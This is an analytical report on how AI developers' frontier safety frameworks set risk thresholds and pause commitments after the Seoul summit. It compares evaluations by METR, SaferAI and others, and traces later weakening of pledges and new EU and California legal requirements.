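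The differences could still matter in practice. Google DeepMind's threshold requires a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause mass casualties, whereas Anthropic's refers to any CBRN weapon. Amazon's threshold, which METR also quotes, requires that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy one. A model that sometimes helped a student make a crude weapon might cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's or Amazon's.

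The baselines in the last column of the table make a bigger difference over time. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, so a model that gives more help always comes closer to the threshold. Microsoft compares its models with what is available at the time, including models whose weights anyone can download. If another company released a dangerous open model, Microsoft's own model would add less danger and might fall below the threshold without having changed. Microsoft's approach makes sense for measuring the harm that one more model would do, but if the whole industry used it, each company could cite the others' models as a reason its own added little danger, while the total risk rose.

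Meta's use of "uniquely" raises the same problem. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that the word's meaning was unclear. On one reading, a model that enables an attack would not be critical if a competitor's model could enable it too.

All five companies use words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "substantial" where they could have used a number. Meta explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to measure uplift definitively, and that its senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. xAI's draft also proposed limits on scores in published tests, but left the limits as "X%" and offered only examples. The example was 15% for a virology test on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and 65% for another biology test on which GPT-4, by then an old model, had scored 82.2%. Such limits are easy to check, but a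 test score only loosely indicates whether someone could make a weapon.

### What METR found in the twelve policies

In March 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. One of the nine was from Magic, which was not an original signatory. So eight of the original 16 signatories had set capability thresholds around the time of the deadline, or seven not counting xAI's unfinished draft.

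A company could lack a capability threshold without breaching the Seoul commitments, because the text allowed other kinds of threshold. Nvidia, for instance, sorts its models into risk categories by their capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Cohere departs further from the usual approach by concentrating on risks to its business customers, including malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

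Slightly fewer policies included conditions for halting. METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight policies and for halting development in seven. Amazon and Naver covered only deployment, and Magic only development. Six of the original 16 companies combined capability thresholds with both conditions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) say four of those six have since weakened or dropped such promises.

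In the December 2025 edition, METR again found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, from the same nine companies. xAI had since replaced its draft, and METR now credited the company with a condition for halting deployment, which brought that total to nine. METR also added Nvidia to the companies with a condition for halting development, which brought that total to eight. It listed Nvidia's document under the same title as before, without a version number, so METR may have read the same text differently.

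METR's figures show how many policies contain an element, but not how strong it is. For example, METR counts both Google DeepMind's "may" and Microsoft's "will" as conditions for halting. METR also warns that some of the policies differ substantially and that listing them is not an endorsement.

### Success or failure

On 19 February 2025, the Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit watchdog, announced its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the original 16 companies on the quality of their written policies and, where there was evidence, on how they had carried them out. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project found that ten of the 16, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. It considered all the companies' thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited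 many of the companies with addressing serious dangers, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

Some of the ten companies had published documents. Meta had published a full framework and xAI a draft. The Midas Project gave six F grades, and METR lists six original signatories without a severe-risk framework. The Midas Project's announcement does not name the companies that failed, but if they are the same six, the other four had published something that lacked at least one component. The grades also depend on how one organisation weighed the parts of the pledge, so they are weaker evidence than the count of documents.

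Wildeford reached a much more positive conclusion in the same month. He wrote that voluntary commitments were "continuing to work as designed", since every leading company investing billions in AI now had a framework. He saw Mistral, France's national champion, as the notable exception because it had promised a framework and not produced one. He worried that nobody seemed to care, because such promises work only if people shame the companies that break them. He did not mention the three other original signatories without a framework.

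However, Wildeford also thought that the commitments mostly lacked detail and needed much clearer thresholds, so he and The Midas Project largely agreed about the documents. He was impressed that the pledge had led large companies to write them at all, whereas The Midas Project compared them with everything the companies had promised.

No company seems to have replied publicly to the tracker, but several have presented their frameworks as keeping the promise. Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety* describes its publication as consistent with the company's endorsement of the Seoul commitments. Microsoft traces its framework to the pledge, and Meta describes its own framework as in line with the pledge.

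A week before the summit, Meta published a framework that focused on severe risks and set thresholds. The Center for AI Policy commended Meta for fulfilling its commitments, though it criticised the company for considering only deliberate misuse and for its ambiguous thresholds, but the Midas Project counted Meta among the companies that had fallen short. The pledge said that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the thresholds. Meta's own managers can make that assessment, since they decide what counts as "significant uplift", but an outsider with the same test results could not say with any confidence whether a model had breached a threshold.

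## What has happened to the thresholds since Paris

The six signatories that had published no framework by the Paris summit seem to have published none since. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name them as 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Their study comes from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and they were still revising it in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, confirms the finding for Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. An earlier table from the same institute listed Z.ai's framework as published, but the 2026 index urges the company to publish one, so the earlier entry was probably a mistake. For the other four companies, SaferAI's list is the latest evidence.

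Mistral may have an unpublished framework. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must supply a framework to the EU AI Office. Supplying one privately would not satisfy the Seoul pledge, which was to publish it. When Axios asked Mistral about its failing grade in the index, the company replied that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. This is a reasonable complaint about the grading, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework.

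Z.ai has signed a Chinese industry pledge that calls for companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines". The most detailed Chinese thresholds come from the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was not in Seoul. In July 2025 the laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The laboratory offered the framework as a voluntary model for other developers.

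### How good the twelve frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54%, so most companies could score much higher by adopting one another's practices.

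The companies scored worst on defining their risk tolerance (the greatest risk they will accept), which is the subject closest to the Seoul pledge. All scored below 25%. Meta came first with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had set one. Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on what their tolerance should be.

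The Seoul text did not require a risk tolerance in this sense, but it did call for companies to explain how they chose their thresholds. The study's closest test of that duty is whether a company shows that the safeguards it requires at each threshold would keep the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, for linking the security it recommends at each level to what a thief could do with the model. Half the companies scored 10% or less. Most companies have therefore published their thresholds, at least in words, without justifying where they set them.

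OpenAI and xAI have at least put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. Under OpenAI's definition, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's policy covers events that cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It would cover an attack of this kind that killed 500 people and did little other damage, but OpenAI's definition would not.

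Neither company gives the probability at which such a risk becomes intolerable. xAI refers to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what chance of severe harm OpenAI would accept. xAI's definition covers only deliberate misuse, and the company sets no comparable tolerance for losing control of a model.

There are reasons to treat the percentages with some caution. SaferAI took its criteria from a framework its own researchers proposed, and it describes them as aspirational. The scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company can score badly if it publishes little, and a company can score well on promises it ignores. Scoring also involved judgement, although two further researchers reviewed every score.

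SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. This is a clear conflict of interest, which the study discloses. It matters for G42's rank but hardly for the general finding, since the median is still 18% without G42. The framework wording that Stelling and colleagues quote is also stronger evidence than the scores, because readers can check it themselves.

### The retreat from promises to pause

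The frameworks have changed since Paris. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them from 2026. The important change came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with two lists for each threshold, one of what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

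Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it would delay until it had matched them. Anthropic would need to know a lot about other companies to establish either condition, and neither is likely to hold in a close race.

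The table compares earlier and later wording from four companies. Anthropic's original wording comes from PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The Google DeepMind and xAI quotations are from Stelling and colleagues, and Meta's later definition is from the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| Company and subject | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
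| Anthropic, pausing | 2023: the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | February 2026: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its recommendations for the industry |
| Google DeepMind, models that speed up AI research | Version 2.0: "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Version 3.0: "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
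| Google DeepMind, safety cases | Version 2.0: "will be updated" | Version 3.0: "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Meta, "critical" risk | February 2025: the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | April 2026: also covers continued development that could "substantially contribute" to one |
| xAI, telling law enforcement | February 2025 draft: "immediately" | August 2025: "we may notify" |

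Anthropic's main argument is that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

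Anthropic also admitted that thresholds had worked less well than it had hoped, and that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This is a serious problem for the Seoul approach, which depended on companies being able to tell whether a model had breached a threshold. Anthropic chose to apply the safeguards anyway in these doubtful cases.

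Competition is a less convincing reason to rewrite the policy in February 2026. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the previous version already had an exception for it. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, similarly defends the company by saying that the policy had always left room to revise key commitments if competitors did not adopt them, although it easily gave the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". But the old policy required Anthropic to stop unless an exception applied, whereas the new one requires it to wait only in two unusual situations.

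In return, Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. By July 2026, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. That is better than saying nothing, but it commits the company only to considering a pause, which makes the promise very hard to break.

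Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. In version 3.0, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons was a model that could "significantly help" a capable team make something far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May 2026, the threshold has required a more capable model, one that can replace scarce, world-leading experts, but only harm comparable to COVID-19. It is therefore hard to say whether the new threshold is stricter. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice since February, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

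The other companies' changes are smaller or harder to judge. OpenAI still promises to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds. Its April 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and its safeguards must remain more protective than those of the other developers. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework similarly lets the company justify releasing a model because it adds little risk to what competitors already offer.

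xAI's draft had included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, a model that xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber capabilities. The final version does contain numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but these apply to the risk left after safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting them to decisions about release.

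### The 2026 index

In July 2026 the institute published its index, in which seven outside experts graded nine companies. It concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also objected that every developer now lets itself relax its rules if competitors do not follow similar ones, and that this encourages a race to the bottom.

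The index's description of Anthropic is fair, but the index groups together changes of very different sizes. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had never firmly promised to halt, so the company had little to void. Meta widened its definition of critical risk in one respect, as the table shows, and its new framework added risks from loss of control. But according to the index, Meta disclosed no specific thresholds for testing chemical and biological risks.

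The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and several of its reviewers have long warned about advanced AI, as Axios pointed out. One was Stuart Russell, a critic of the draft Paris statement. The reviewers were hardly neutral, but they gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the highest of any company's, so they did not simply punish the company they criticised most.

The blogger TheZvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless.

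### Whether the Seoul text allows these changes

The Seoul commitments let companies change their approaches if they publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic made the most criticised change, but it has the best procedural defence because it clearly met that condition, with a changelog and a long public explanation. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic with Google DeepMind and xAI, which they say weakened some commitments without clear justification.

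The substance is harder for Anthropic to defend, because the Seoul promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate made no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic can argue that the clause on evolving approaches applies to this promise like any other. It could also argue that the Seoul definitions let companies base thresholds on "other relevant risk factors", which might include the danger that other companies' models already pose. Such a threshold would limit only the risk that Anthropic adds.

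Neither argument is very persuasive. A company's approach to meeting the commitments may evolve, for example by adding a new test or safeguard, but continuing when the safeguards are inadequate does not meet a promise to stop. The second argument also fits poorly with Anthropic's own policy, which says the company will admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms and then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The Seoul text does not mention benefits as a reason to exceed a threshold.

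However, no one has yet shown that Anthropic developed or released a model that the Seoul promise would have forbidden. The change removed a constraint on future decisions. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's competitor clauses raise a milder form of the same problem, since they too could let a company proceed with weaker safeguards than its thresholds would otherwise require.

### What the law now requires

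Thresholds are no longer purely voluntary for companies in Europe or California. Signing the EU's Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, is optional, but Zhang and colleagues explain that if developers of the most capable models don't sign, they must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed, xAI has accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has declined.

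Under Measure 4.1, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, a company must set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk it identifies, justify them, and add a safety margin in case it has misjudged the risk or its safeguards fail. Zhang and colleagues add that a company should define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. This is stricter than the Seoul wording, especially on justification, but the company still decides where to set the thresholds.

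California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The risk of a fine encourages companies to follow their frameworks, but it also gives them another reason to word their commitments vaguely.

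SB 53 sets a common threshold by defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition.

The law identifies which harms developers should consider, but it does not set a common threshold. It does not specify how likely a harm must be before they have to stop, or what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Aviation rules, by contrast, set a one-in-a-billion limit on the probability of a crash.

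Anthropic uses its own definition of "catastrophic risk" alongside the legal one. Its separate compliance framework for these laws uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the term means something far worse, such as an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems. That policy is voluntary, and it is the document in which Anthropic changed its promise to pause.

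### Governments since Paris

No common threshold appears to have come from the AI summit India hosted in February 2026, the international network of AI safety institutes or any UN process. Zhang and colleagues see an emerging global convergence on requiring safety frameworks, but agreeing to require a type of document does not settle how much risk is too much.

Developers still describe common rules as something for the future. In July 2026 Anthropic urged countries to harmonise their regulation, including the evidence they require, "to avoid a race to the bottom". The same month, Axios reported warnings at a UN conference in Geneva about the consequences if governments did not quickly strengthen global governance.

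Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers depend on several well-resourced companies, including ones in the US and China, stopping together on identical and verifiable terms. None of the companies has said what should trigger a pause. They would need to agree on a trigger first, and ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on much the same question before Paris.
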